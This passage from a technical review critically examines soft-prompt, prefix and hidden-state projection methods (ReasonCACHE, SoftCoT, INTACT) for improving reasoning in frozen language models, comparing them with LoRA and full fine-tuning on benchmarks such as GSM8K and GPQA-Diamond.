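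Corruption raises scores by an average of 3.2 points over an ordinary soft prompt. Fan and colleagues report gains of 4% to 8% in their abstract, but only two of the nine rows reach 4 points. The larger gain, 8.7 points, is for Llama-2-13B on AQuA, where the model with the soft prompt scored barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Fan and colleagues also cite a gain of 8.8 points for Llama-3-8B on AQuA, but they calculate it from a starting score of 33.7%, which is the model's MATH result in the table. The AQuA scores give a gain of 4.0 points.

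Further tests on Llama-3-8B show that the method has to pick both the right questions and the right vector. When Fan and colleagues corrupted the prompt for every question, GSM8K accuracy was 65.8%, almost the same as with no corruption. When they masked a vector at random, accuracy dropped to 51.3%, far below that of the frozen model without a soft prompt. ACT, an existing technique that reduces attention to positions that attract too much of it, also lowered accuracy, to 52.6%.

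An obvious missing control is to have the model answer the suspect questions again with the soft prompt switched off. Since the frozen model sometimes succeeds where the soft prompt fails, this simpler procedure might recover some of the same answers. The corruption method also requires a lot of computation. It must generate a complete solution to determine whether to intervene, compute gradients for the saliency scores, and then generate a second solution for each suspect question.

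Fan and colleagues did not train LoRA or the full model on the same data, so their scores don't measure how far soft prompts fall short of full fine-tuning.

### ReasonCACHE's two experiments

Gupta and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with ReasonCACHE, their per-layer prefix, training both on worked solutions. Their first experiment used LLaMA-2 7B, which is older than the Llama 3 series. Training made three passes over MetaMathQA, roughly 400,000 mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions, and they tested the results on GSM8K and MATH.

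The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OpenThoughts-3, a dataset of long solutions in mathematics, physics and logical puzzles. Gupta and colleagues kept only the solutions that fit within 4,096 tokens and trained for 13 passes. They tested on GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and stopped the model's reasoning after 4,096 tokens by inserting "Final Answer:". They set this limit partly because the fast text-generation software vLLM did not support per-layer prefixes, and the alternative was slow on very long solutions.

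Each experiment compared the prefix with worked examples in the prompt, a soft prompt, LoRA and full supervised fine-tuning. Every trained method started from the same model and used the same training examples. At test time the model always picked the most probable next token and gave one answer per question.

On GSM8K and MATH, the prefix beat the worked examples, the soft prompt and LoRA. Gupta and colleagues report the accuracies in a bar chart and give no exact figures in the text. Full fine-tuning kept its lead on GSM8K when training data were plentiful, though they write on their project page that the prefix "closes much of the gap to high-data SFT". They claim to surpass full fine-tuning only on GPQA-Diamond, where the prefix scored 41.92%, ahead of both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

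Wang and colleagues found the reverse ranking of prefix and LoRA on classification with a handful of examples, where a 32-vector prefix trailed LoRA in all six comparisons. The prefix's starting point may explain part of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues can initialise the prefix from worked examples, so it starts out equivalent to ordinary prompting. With little data, their prefix matched or exceeded ordinary prompting, while LoRA and full fine-tuning tended to overfit. Their prefixes could also be much longer than 32 positions.

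No method improved on AIME. The untrained model scored about 13%, the prefix stayed there, and LoRA and full fine-tuning dropped to about 10%. On the 60 problems from the two years, that is a drop from eight correct answers to six, which is too small to show that changing the weights did harm or that using a prefix prevented it. Gupta and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the 4,096-token filter, which removed the long solutions that competition problems tend to need. The limit at test time would have had a similar effect. It is therefore still unknown whether training a prefix on longer solutions can improve results on harder mathematics.

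### How large was the lead on GPQA-Diamond?

A score of 41.92% on 198 questions means 83 correct answers. The standard error is

√(0.4192 × 0.5808 / 198) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 35% to 49%. This covers only the luck of which questions are in the test. Gupta and colleagues mention no repeated training runs with different random seeds and give no error bars, so the variation from one run to another is unknown.

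They report that the prefix was 11% more accurate than SFT, without defining the percentage. It could be relative to the SFT score, or it could be a difference in percentage points, and the two readings imply very different results:

| Meaning of "11%" | Implied SFT score | Lead of the prefix | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gain | 75 correct, 37.9% | 8 questions, 4.0 points | 4.9 points |
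| Percentage points | 61 correct, 30.8% | 22 questions, 11.1 points | 4.8 points |

Gupta and colleagues may mean points here, since elsewhere in the paper they write "44%" for a GSM8K difference that they also give as 44.8 points. But they could equally have calculated this figure as a ratio.

The standard errors in the table assume that the two models' results are independent, but both models answered the same questions. The comparison therefore depends on the questions that only one model got right. Suppose there were 50 of these. If the 11% is relative, the prefix led by 8 questions, which means it alone was right on 29 of the 50 and the fine-tuned model alone was right on 21. Chance would often produce a split that uneven, so the experiment shows that the prefix roughly matched full fine-tuning on GPQA-Diamond. If the 11% means percentage points, the lead was 22 questions and the split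 was 36 to 14. Chance would rarely produce that, so the prefix probably did better than this particular SFT run.

The SFT run may have been weaker than necessary. Gupta and colleagues tried six or more prefix lengths and two ways of initialising the prefix, but they list only one learning rate for SFT. They also trained every method for 13 passes, and SFT, which adjusts billions of weights, is more likely to overfit in that many passes than training a short prefix. An earlier SFT checkpoint might have scored higher.

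Choosing the best of several configurations can also inflate a score. If six prefixes were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 4 points above their average by luck. The real effect would be smaller, because prefixes trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. Gupta and colleagues say they chose settings by validation performance, which removes this bias as long as the validation questions are separate from the 198 test questions.

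### Shorter solutions and the token limit

On GPQA-Diamond, the prefix model's solutions were 34% shorter than the SFT model's. LoRA's solutions were shorter still, but less accurate. Gupta and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning stores a procedure in the weights, which the model must write out step by step before using, while a prefix makes the procedure available in the cache from the start. They did not test this conjecture directly.

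A simpler explanation may be the test's token limit, which would also affect the accuracy comparison. The test stopped every model at 4,096 tokens and forced it to answer, so a model that writes longer solutions would more often have to answer before it finished reasoning. Full fine-tuning may have taught the model to imitate the long training solutions more closely, which may have lowered its accuracy under this limit. Measuring how often each method reached the limit, or testing with a higher one, would help separate the two explanations.

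Shorter solutions do make the model cheaper to run, even after allowing for the prefix. Take a question of 200 tokens, for which the SFT model writes 3,000 tokens. Each new token attends to the question and to everything written so far, so attention has to compare about

3,000 × 200 + 3,000² / 2 = 5.1 million

pairs of positions in each head. With a 256-position prefix and a solution 34% shorter, the total is

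1,980 × (200 + 256) + 1,980² / 2 ≈ 2.9 million

This is 44% less, and the model also runs its feed-forward networks 34% fewer times while writing. For a short arithmetic problem, the prefix uses more resources overall than SFT unless it shortens the solution enough to offset the extra positions.

The reduction in computation on GSM8K is much clearer when the prefix is compared with worked examples in the prompt. The prefix scored 44.8 points higher than the best prompt with examples, and it used 90% less computation because the model no longer had to process the examples each time. But the prefix was trained on about 400,000 examples, while the prompt held only as many as fit, so most of the accuracy gap could come from the extra data.

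### Savings in data and parameters

Gupta and colleagues found that the prefix needed 59% less training data than LoRA to reach 50% accuracy on GSM8K. This percentage would be different at other accuracy levels. Their training sets varied in size by a factor of nearly 10,000, and the prefix consistently outperformed LoRA when data were scarce.

The parameter saving, 46%, refers to the same 50% target. Some arithmetic helps to make sense of it. LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers, and its keys and values are both 4,096 numbers wide. One prefix position therefore takes

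32 × 2 × 4,096 = 262,144 parameters

while each unit of LoRA rank on the key and value matrices takes

32 × 2 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288 parameters

Each unit of LoRA rank adds as many parameters as two prefix positions, so a rank-8 LoRA is the same size as a 16-position prefix. Gupta and colleagues found that the prefix was more accurate than LoRA at every size they compared, and that it kept improving with size after LoRA had levelled off.

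Gupta and colleagues count only the stored prefix, not the network that can generate it during training, which may be much larger. The 46% saving is therefore in storage, and training the prefix may well involve more parameters than training LoRA.

### Did LoRA get a fair test?

Gupta and colleagues describe their LoRA baseline in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they apply LoRA only to the key and value projections, with ranks from 1 to 128. In an appendix, they use ranks from 8 to 128, search over several placements and report the best. One of those placements covers the query, key and value matrices and the feed-forward networks. The first version would have put LoRA at a disadvantage.

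The best evidence for this is Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a series of experiments by an AI company on when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than LoRA on the feed-forward networks alone. Parameter count doesn't explain the gap, since the attention version had about 250 million parameters (rank 256) and the feed-forward version about 240 million (rank 128). Applying LoRA to both did no better than applying it to the feed-forward networks alone. Attention-only LoRA also did worse on a small subset of OpenThoughts-3, the dataset that Gupta and colleagues used for GPQA-Diamond.

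A test for PEFT's *Method comparison*, a benchmark in Hugging Face's library of adapter methods, gave a consistent result. Rank-10 LoRA on the feed-forward networks scored higher than rank-32 LoRA on the query and value matrices, which scored 48.2% with a matching number of parameters.

Restricting LoRA to keys and values allows a like-for-like test of the theory that a prefix can add directions a low-rank update cannot, because a prefix also acts by supplying keys and values. But the restriction makes the comparison a poor guide to which method practitioners should choose, since they can also apply LoRA to the feed-forward networks.

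The learning rates raise a separate doubt, whichever description of the placement is correct. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate for each method on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA worked best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found about the same ratio on Qwen3-4B. Gupta and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for every method on MetaMathQA, but on OpenThoughts-3 they used 0.00001 for SFT and 0.001 for LoRA, a ratio of 100. The ideal ratio depends partly on a constant that scales LoRA's update, so ten is only a guide, but ratios of 1 and 100 are unlikely to have both been good choices.

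The low learning rate on MetaMathQA could have limited the prefix too. Training took about 9,400 steps, and the usual optimiser moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. Because their rate declined over the run, a number in a directly trained prefix could move by only about 0.1 in total. A generating network can move it further, because each prefix number depends on many weights whose small changes add up. This may partly explain why Gupta and colleagues got better results with the network than without it. The low rate probably affected the soft prompt on MetaMathQA most. Its learning rate was a fiftieth of what Fan and colleagues used for their soft prompts, so its modest score may understate what soft prompts can do.

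Batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, may also matter. In a test on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts-3, Thinking Machines found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batches got larger, whatever its rank. The gap was small at a batch size of 32, which Gupta and colleagues used for OpenThoughts-3, but they used 128 for MetaMathQA.

Their GSM8K results also suggest that LoRA performed below its potential. With plentiful data, full fine-tuning beat the prefix, which beat LoRA. But Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized reasoning datasets if it is applied to all layers and has enough parameters for the data.

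LoRA's placement and learning rate are more likely causes of its shortfall against full fine-tuning than a lack of parameters, at least at the highest rank. Thinking Machines cites research showing that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorising a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. Rank-128 LoRA on the keys and values of LLaMA-2 7B has 67 million parameters, enough for 134 million bits. The 400,000 solutions in MetaMathQA would have to average more than 335 tokens each to exceed that, which is long for a school mathematics problem. If better settings had brought LoRA level with full fine-tuning, it would have beaten the prefix on GSM8K.

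This argument is weakened by the fact that Thinking Machines' supervised experiments measured how well the models predicted the tokens of example solutions and did not score their final answers. Two models can predict those tokens equally well and still differ in how often they reach the right answer. Other researchers still see a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Tastan's *LoFT* presents a variant of LoRA that makes the optimiser treat the low-rank update more like a change to all the weights. The paper reports that this variant substantially narrows the gap and consistently outperforms standard LoRA methods.

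The ReasonCACHE experiments have no well-known replication. A useful replication would tune the learning rate separately for each method, apply LoRA to every layer, and repeat each training run with several seeds. Until then, the savings of 59% and 46% have been shown only against LoRA as Gupta and colleagues configured it.

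## How do hidden states become a prompt, and does this raise accuracy?

Because a projection module computes new vectors for each question, it could in principle give the frozen model information about that particular problem. Two such methods, SoftCoT and INTACT, raise GSM8K accuracy by between half a point and about five points over a well-prompted frozen model. Neither team ran full fine-tuning on the same models. Both compared their methods with LoRA instead, and the outcome depends heavily on which solutions LoRA was trained on.

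### From an assistant's states to soft thoughts

SoftCoT's small frozen assistant reads an instruction before the question and its four placeholder tokens. In the instruction, Xu and colleagues ask for four tokens that would help another model solve the problem, such as the numbers and operations it needs. The assistant never writes these tokens. Its last hidden state h_i at each placeholder, which can draw on the whole question, goes through the trained linear layer, a single matrix W:

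t_i = W·h_i,  for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

In the main model's input, these four vectors follow the model's own instruction, the question, and a warning that the hints come from a weaker assistant and may be wrong.

If y is a written solution from the training set, followed by the final answer, the loss is

L(W) = −Σ_t log p(y_t | instruction, question, t_1, …, t_4, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Gradients pass back through the frozen main model to W and stop there. Xu and colleagues made ten passes over each training set, with a learning rate of 0.00001, on a single GPU.

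Because W is the same for every question, anything specific to a question has to come from the assistant's states. Let h̄_i be the average state at placeholder i over all questions. Then

W·h_i = W·h̄_i + W·(h_i − h̄_i)

The term W·h̄_i is the same for every problem, so it acts as an ordinary soft prompt. Only W·(h_i − h̄_i) can carry information about the specific problem. SoftCoT could therefore raise accuracy even if the assistant model contributed nothing useful. Training four constant vectors with the same loss would show how much the soft prompt alone improves accuracy, but the SoftCoT experiments do not include this control.

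### SoftCoT's results

Xu and colleagues compared SoftCoT with the frozen model alone and with a version in which the assistant writes a hint of 24 ordinary tokens. They also trained rank-16 LoRA and Coconut, an earlier method in which the model uses its last hidden state as its next input instead of writing a token. Coconut originally retrained all the weights of GPT-2, a much smaller model, but Xu and colleagues used LoRA to train it on the larger models.

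| Model and dataset | Frozen model alone | Text hint | LoRA | Coconut | SoftCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 79.61 ± 0.81 | 80.76 ± 1.53 | 75.66 | 76.12 | 81.03 ± 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASDiv-Aug | 86.78 ± 0.63 | 86.96 ± 0.46 | 86.67 | 86.80 | 87.19 ± 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA | 54.65 ± 2.43 | 55.83 ± 2.98 | 52.36 | 53.15 | 56.30 ± 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrategyQA | 65.63 ± 3.31 | 66.55 ± 3.99 | – | – | 69.04 ± 1.23 |
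| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 83.70 ± 0.78 | 84.85 ± 0.35 | 81.80 | 82.49 | 85.81 ± 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASDiv-Aug | 87.19 ± 0.28 | 88.63 ± 1.05 | 86.80 | 86.90 | 88.90 ± 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AQuA | 64.53 ± 3.27 | 64.96 ± 2.83 | 62.60 | 63.39 | 72.44 ± 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrategyQA | 49.65 ± 3.18 | 52.71 ± 2.65 | – | – | 60.61 ± 1.55 |

All scores are percentages, and both models are the instruction-tuned versions. ASDiv-Aug has 1,038 arithmetic word problems with randomly replaced numbers, and StrategyQA has 458 yes-or-no questions that require several unstated facts. The figures after ± show the spread over five random seeds, which may reflect only the sampling of answers and not repeated training. LoRA and Coconut were each run once. Xu and colleagues also tested SoftCoT on a set of date questions that it wasn't trained on.

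SoftCoT has the highest score in every row, but on math with Llama the plain-text hint does nearly as well. On GSM8K, SoftCoT adds 1.42 points to the frozen model's score and the text hint adds 1.15. The 0.27-point difference is fewer than four of the 1,319 questions. If the spreads are standard deviations, run-to-run variation alone gives that difference a standard error of about 0.7 points, so there is no evidence that SoftCoT's vectors work better than the text hint here.

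The text hints can also contain very little information. For a problem about how fast a man runs, one hint consisted of "a", "miles", "week", "days", "3-mile" and "run". The model solved the problem with this hint and failed without it, although the hint contains no useful calculation. The extra wording in the prompt or luck in sampling may explain part of the improvement.

The Qwen2.5-7B results are better evidence for SoftCoT. On AQuA, SoftCoT beats the text hint by 7.5 points, or about 19 of 254 questions, with a standard error of 1.6 points from run-to-run variation. The 11-point gain on StrategyQA is harder to interpret because the frozen model scored 49.65%, no better than chance, while Llama scored 65.63% without training. Qwen may have answered in a format that the scoring rules often failed to parse, in which case training could have raised the score by correcting the format.

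Results on the newer Qwen3-8B support the gain on AQuA but not the one on StrategyQA. SoftCoT raised AQuA accuracy from 70.00% to 75.04%, while the text hint reached only 70.16%. StrategyQA accuracy rose from 69.87% to 70.17%, and GSM8K accuracy from 91.86% to 92.48%. AQuA's larger training set, which has 97,467 examples, 13 times as many as GSM8K's, may explain part of the AQuA gain but not all of it, since Llama gained only 1.65 points from the same set.

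LoRA scored below the frozen model on every dataset where Xu and colleagues tried it, which they attribute to forgetting. On GSM8K, Llama answered about 52 fewer questions correctly with LoRA, too large a drop to be explained by the choice of test questions. But this result comes from one run at one rank, and they report no separate learning rate for LoRA, a setting that matters a great deal according to Thinking Machines. In the INTACT experiments, described below, LoRA beat the frozen model by a wide margin on the same benchmark when trained on fuller solutions.

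### Voting and SoftCoT++

Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer improves the frozen model much more than SoftCoT does. With ten solutions per question, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.61% to 90.36%. With the same voting, Xu and colleagues measured 90.43% for the text hint and 90.63% for SoftCoT. SoftCoT can be combined with voting, but its lead over the frozen model is then only 0.27 points. Voting also takes a lot of compute, since the model has to write ten solutions.

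Voting depends on variety among the solutions, which SoftCoT limits. The assistant always produces the same hidden states for a given question, so every sampled solution starts from the same four vectors. *SoftCoT++* (2025), a follow-up paper by Xu and colleagues, gives the assistant several different sets of initial tokens, which produce different sets of soft thoughts. A contrastive term in the training loss pushes these sets of soft thoughts apart. The main model writes a solution from each set, and a vote selects the final answer.

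Xu and colleagues report that SoftCoT++ beat ordinary SoftCoT with voting on five benchmarks, using Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models, and that sampling several solutions from each set of soft thoughts improved it further. Adding small random changes to the soft thoughts alone had worked about as well as sampling the text. They also show that voting helps only when the model already reasons well. For example, if a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, a vote among three independent answers is right 64.8% of the time. If the model's accuracy is only 40%, the vote lowers it to 35.2%. The baselines all scale by sampling text, so the SoftCoT++ results don't help compare soft thoughts with full fine-tuning.

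### Reruns by other groups

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models*, trained SoftCoT on Qwen3-4B as a baseline for their own method and found almost no effect. On the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, the frozen model solved 30 and SoftCoT 29. On 792 problems from OlympiadBench, the frozen model scored 20.71% and SoftCoT 20.96%, a difference of two problems. LoRA reached 24.12% on OlympiadBench but solved only 28 of the AIME problems. On two programming benchmarks, SoftCoT improved the score by 0.4 points and 1.9 points, the latter equal to about three problems. These tests are harder than most of those in the original SoftCoT paper, and the training set had only 1,832 mathematics problems.

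Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, obtained much worse results for SoftCoT. They first fine-tuned each model on written solutions, then trained SoftCoT and the other methods from that checkpoint. On GSM8K, SoftCoT and written reasoning both scored 14.9% with Llama-3.2-1B, but SoftCoT scored lower with the 3B model (26.9% against 29.5%) and the 8B model (36.8% against 49.5%).

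This is a poor replication of SoftCoT's intended use, because the starting model had already lost, or never had, most of the ability that SoftCoT is meant to preserve. Xu and colleagues' frozen 8B model scored 79.61% on the same benchmark. The baseline figures also need some caution, because Liu and colleagues report inconsistent 3B scores for SemCoT, another method that uses an assistant. Their discussion gives 73.5% and 6.6% on two benchmarks, but their table gives 52.5% and 32.7%.

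Reruns can also use different settings from the original. *CIRF* (2026) trained SoftCoT with five soft tokens and a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times the original rate. Even a simple baseline's results can vary widely between groups. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports 59.7% for a small Qwen model trained to write out its reasoning, while an earlier paper reported 50.6%.

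In the closest replication of SoftCoT, *INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) used the original training script on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured 81.0% on GSM8K, almost exactly the published 81.03%. This confirms SoftCoT's score but not its gain over the frozen model, because *INTACT* did not report the frozen model's accuracy under the same test conditions.

### How INTACT builds its vectors

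INTACT has no assistant. A small trained network, the encoder, reads the main model's own hidden states and produces four blocks of four vectors each. Write x for the question, v_j for block j, f for the encoder and H for the frozen model's last-layer states. Then

v_j = f(H([x, v_1, …, v_(j−1)]))

Given a 60-token question, the frozen model passes 60 hidden states to the encoder, which returns four vectors. The frozen model processes those too, and the encoder uses the resulting 64 states to produce the next four vectors. After four rounds, the input has 76 positions. The model then writes its reasoning and answer as text, without the encoder.

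The encoder has six transformer layers, in which four trained query vectors gather information from the hidden states and from each other. It scales all its output vectors to the same learned length before passing them to the main model. It has 107 million parameters, about 13 times as many as SoftCoT's projection for Llama-3.1-8B but far fewer than the main model.

### Distillation from written steps

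Training has two stages, and both update only the encoder. In Stage 1, the encoder learns to produce blocks that can replace written steps. Suppose a solution reads "12 × 8 = 96", "96 − 5 = 91", "91 / 7 = 13". The frozen model reads the question and the first step, and predicts the rest of the solution token by token. It then predicts the same tokens with the first block in place of the written step. To predict the 96 at the start of the next step, it must recover that number from the block or work it out again.

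Tire and colleagues compare the two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. For two contexts A and B followed by the same text u, the average divergence per token is

D(A ‖ B; u) = (1/|u|) Σ_t KL(p(· | A, u_<t) ‖ p(· | B, u_<t))

If the solution has steps z_1 to z_S and answer y, the loss for replacing the first i steps is

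L_sub = D([x, z_1, …, z_i] ‖ [x, v_1, …, v_i]; [z_(i+1), …, z_S, y])

Training covers i = 1 to 4, stopping earlier if the solution is too short. The loss only requires a block to affect the model's next predictions in the same way as the step it replaces, so the block need not resemble that step.

This loss covers only the continuations in the training data, which are terse calculations. At test time, the model writes its own text and might go wrong in ways that never appear there. Tire and colleagues therefore let the model write a solution ŷ with all four blocks in place and add a preservation loss:

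L_pre = D(x ‖ [x, v_1, …, v_4]; ŷ)

L_pre penalises the blocks for moving the model's predictions away from those it would make for the same text without them. It has a weight of about 0.3 in the total loss and applies only when all four blocks are present. It partly conflicts with L_sub, which rewards blocks that change the model's predictions as written steps would.

Stage 2 trains the encoder on rewards for correct answers, much as GRPO does, with a group of eight solutions for each question. If a solution's reward is r, its advantage is

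A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The loss is

L_RL = −(1/8) Σ_g A_g × (average log-probability of the tokens in solution g)

Tire and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in some but not all of four initial attempts, since identical rewards give no training signal. For Llama-3.2-3B, Stage 1 took 6.2 hours on one H100 GPU and Stage 2 took 10.3.

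### Accuracy on GSM8K

Tire and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each of four models on GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K with solutions in compact arithmetic steps. They also either trained two LoRA baselines or quoted published results for them. One baseline was trained on the same compact steps, and the other on Llama-Nemotron, a mixture of mathematics, science and code with complete worked solutions.

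| Model | Frozen, bare question | Frozen, chat format | INTACT Stage 1 | INTACT Stage 2 | LoRA, terse steps | LoRA, full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.0 | 47.3 | 44.2 ± 1.0 | 48.7 ± 1.3 | 61.6 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.8 | 71.6 | 77.9 ± 0.3 | 79.3 ± 0.4 | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.3 | 78.4 | 83.7 ± 0.6 | 83.6 ± 0.7 | 74.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.6 | – | 78.0 ± 2.0 | 79.7 ± 0.5 | 74.8 | 81.8 |

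The scores are percentages, and the spread is across three separately trained encoders. Stage 2 beats the frozen model in all four cases, and the encoders also raised scores on three other arithmetic benchmarks.

The size of the gain depends on how the frozen model is prompted. The largest gain, 11.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, is over a baseline in which the model received only the question, without the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat. On 97% of problems, the model then kept writing until it reached the 768-token limit. Its accuracy was 76.3% with a limit of 384 tokens but 72.3% with 768, probably because the scoring program sometimes took a number from the extra text as the answer. The chat format largely solved this problem and reduced the gain to 5.2 points. With the better prompt for each Llama model, the gains are 1.4 points at 1B, 3.5 at 3B and 5.2 at 8B. Qwen2.5-3B gains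 2.1 points.

Even the 5.2 points may be too high. Under SoftCoT's test conditions, INTACT scored 82.3% on the 8B model, 2.7 points above the 79.61% that Xu and colleagues measured for the frozen model. Meta reports 84.5% for the same model with eight worked examples in the prompt, which is higher than either INTACT score, though Meta's scoring may differ.

LoRA's accuracy depends on the solutions it is trained on, as the two LoRA columns show. From the 3B models upwards, INTACT beats LoRA trained on the same terse steps by 4.9 to 9.4 points, but LoRA trained on full solutions beats INTACT by 2.1 to 3.7 points. LoRA learns to imitate its training solutions, and the terse ones average about 31 tokens, so a capable model may lose accuracy by giving up its longer reasoning. INTACT can learn from the same steps without adopting their style because the preservation loss keeps the model's writing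 close to the original.

INTACT loses this advantage when the training solutions are good. Tire and colleagues also trained an encoder for Llama-3.2-3B on the Llama-Nemotron mixture. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote the mathematics solutions in this mixture, so LoRA was training the model on the output of a much stronger one. INTACT reached 78.7% on GSM8K and LoRA reached 83.4%, even though INTACT was trained on the same solutions and then had a further stage of training on rewards.

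These LoRA baselines are stronger than SoftCoT's. They have rank 128 and adapt the feed-forward networks as well as attention, as Thinking Machines recommends. At 1B parameters, however, LoRA beat INTACT by 12.9 points even with terse steps. A weak model has less reasoning ability to preserve and more to learn, which favours changing the weights.

### Shorter solutions and latency

INTACT also shortens the text that the model writes. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average GSM8K solution fell from 260.8 tokens to 195.5. Tire and colleagues timed both versions on an H100, one problem at a time:

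| | Frozen model | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Building the vectors | – | 127.5 ms |
| Time per written token | 16.03 ms | 16.67 ms |
| Writing the solution | 4,179.6 ms | 3,258.1 ms |
| Total | 4,179.6 ms | 3,385.6 ms |

The total is 19% lower. Each token takes slightly longer with INTACT, so the whole saving comes from writing fewer of them.

Changing the prompt can save more time than INTACT does. In the chat format, the frozen 3B model wrote 172 tokens on average, which would take about 2,760 ms at 16.03 ms each. Its accuracy was 7.7 points below INTACT's, so INTACT is still a reasonable trade of time for accuracy. On the 8B model, the chat format alone cuts the average from 754 tokens to 186, almost as low as INTACT's 182.

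### What the ablations show about the gain

Tire and colleagues varied the design of the Llama-3.1-8B encoder and altered its vectors at test time. Each result below comes from one encoder after Stage 1, tested with the bare question.

| Version | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 72.3% | 754 |
| Full method | 84.4% | 269 |
| All four blocks built in one step | 82.0% | 522 |
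| Each block built from the question alone | 82.4% | 767 |
| Blocks in shuffled order | 77.0% | 438 |
| Vectors from a different question | 70.9% | 513 |

Building the blocks one at a time, with the frozen model reading each block before the encoder builds the next, adds only about two points of accuracy but has a larger effect on output length. When the encoder built each block from the question alone, the model ran to the token limit on almost every problem and still scored 82.4%. Learning to stop therefore cannot explain the whole gain over the frozen model, although learning to state the answer more clearly might explain some of it.

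Using vectors from another question reduced accuracy below the frozen model's, so the vectors carry information about the question. This does not prove that the information raises accuracy, because misleading vectors may lower the accuracy of a model that relies on them even if correct ones add little.

Tire and colleagues ran a comparison that the SoftCoT experiments lack. They trained an ordinary soft prompt of 16 constant vectors for Llama-3.2-3B on the Llama-Nemotron mixture, with the same two stages as INTACT. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the frozen model scored 68.8%, the soft prompt 70.9% and INTACT 71.1%. The soft prompt thus achieved 2.1 points of INTACT's 2.3-point gain, so there is little sign that computing new vectors for each question improved accuracy in mathematics. INTACT was clearly better in other subjects, with a lead of 9.0 points in science.

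The preservation loss matters much more. Without it, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy dropped from 77.6% to 42.9%, and its solutions shrank to 80 tokens, probably because training the blocks made it write as tersely as the training data. Applying the loss to the reference solutions gave 74.0%, and applying it to text the frozen model wrote without the blocks gave 76.2%. Accuracy rose, to 78.8%, only when the loss was applied to text written with the blocks in place.

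The number of vectors per block had a less regular effect. The score was 73.7% with one vector, 78.0% with two, 78.8% with four and 73.7% with eight. Scores for this model varied by 2.0 points between encoders, so two vectors may be as good as four.

### Are an assistant's states the wrong kind of input?

Liu and colleagues object that methods like SoftCoT depend on an assistant whose hidden states may not suit the main model. Two models can represent the same fact differently, and SoftCoT's linear layer applies the same linear transformation to every state. If the two models' representations are related in a more complicated way, the main model will be unable to use some of the assistant's information. Liu and colleagues see the uneven scores of assistant-based methods in their experiments as a sign of this problem.

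Even a model's own hidden states are evidently not always good inputs for it. Its last-layer states serve to predict the next token, while its first layer is trained on token embeddings. Coconut feeds last-layer states straight back as input, and in the same experiments it scored 32.7% on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, even lower than SoftCoT's 36.8%.

Liu and colleagues address this second mismatch by mixing a hidden state h with e, an average of token embeddings weighted by the model's predicted probabilities:

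z = αh + (1 − α)e

The smaller α is, the closer z must lie to the region that token embeddings occupy. Without this mixing stage, average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 68.8% to 45.3% at 8B and from 52.4% to 44.4% at 3B. The 8B model has separate tables for input and output embeddings, while the smaller models use one table for both, which may explain why its accuracy fell more. Liu and colleagues also train the model's weights, so the size of the effect may differ in a frozen model.

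INTACT removes the mismatch between models because its encoder reads only the main model's states. It still has to turn last-layer states into usable inputs, but it does this with a six-layer network instead of a single matrix. Its losses measure how the vectors affect the main model's predictions. SoftCoT's loss also passes through the main model, so both methods can learn to correct some misalignment.

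In the direct comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, INTACT scored 82.3% on GSM8K and SoftCoT 81.0%. That is a difference of about 17 questions, which is small enough to be chance, especially with only one trained checkpoint for each method. INTACT also used 23% fewer tokens, counting the vectors. Even if its lead in accuracy is real, it may not come from the source of the hidden states, because the methods also differ in the size of the trained module and in the training objective. No ablation gives INTACT's encoder an assistant model's hidden states while keeping everything else the same.

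An experiment in the original SoftCoT paper comes closer to isolating the cause. Xu and colleagues varied the size of the assistant for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured GSM8K accuracy of 85.76% with a 0.5B assistant, 85.81% with 1.5B and 85.84% with 7B. The 7B assistant was apparently the same model it assisted, so there should have been no mismatch between models, yet accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that mismatch did not limit SoftCoT's accuracy on GSM8K. It also suggests that the assistant's skill at mathematics matters little, which would make sense if the vectors act mostly as a soft prompt.

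In *Self-SoftCoT*, Dong, Shan and Li (2026) also had the frozen model produce its own soft thoughts. They report a higher average over five benchmarks than SoftCoT, with 78.42% against 75.06% on Qwen2.5 and 74.55% against 70.52% on Llama-3.1. The SoftCoT averages are identical to the published ones, so they were probably quoted rather than rerun. They also gave each soft token its own projection and trained with reinforcement learning, and either change could have produced the gain even if better-aligned states contributed nothing.

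## What changes when the adapter is trained by reinforcement learning?

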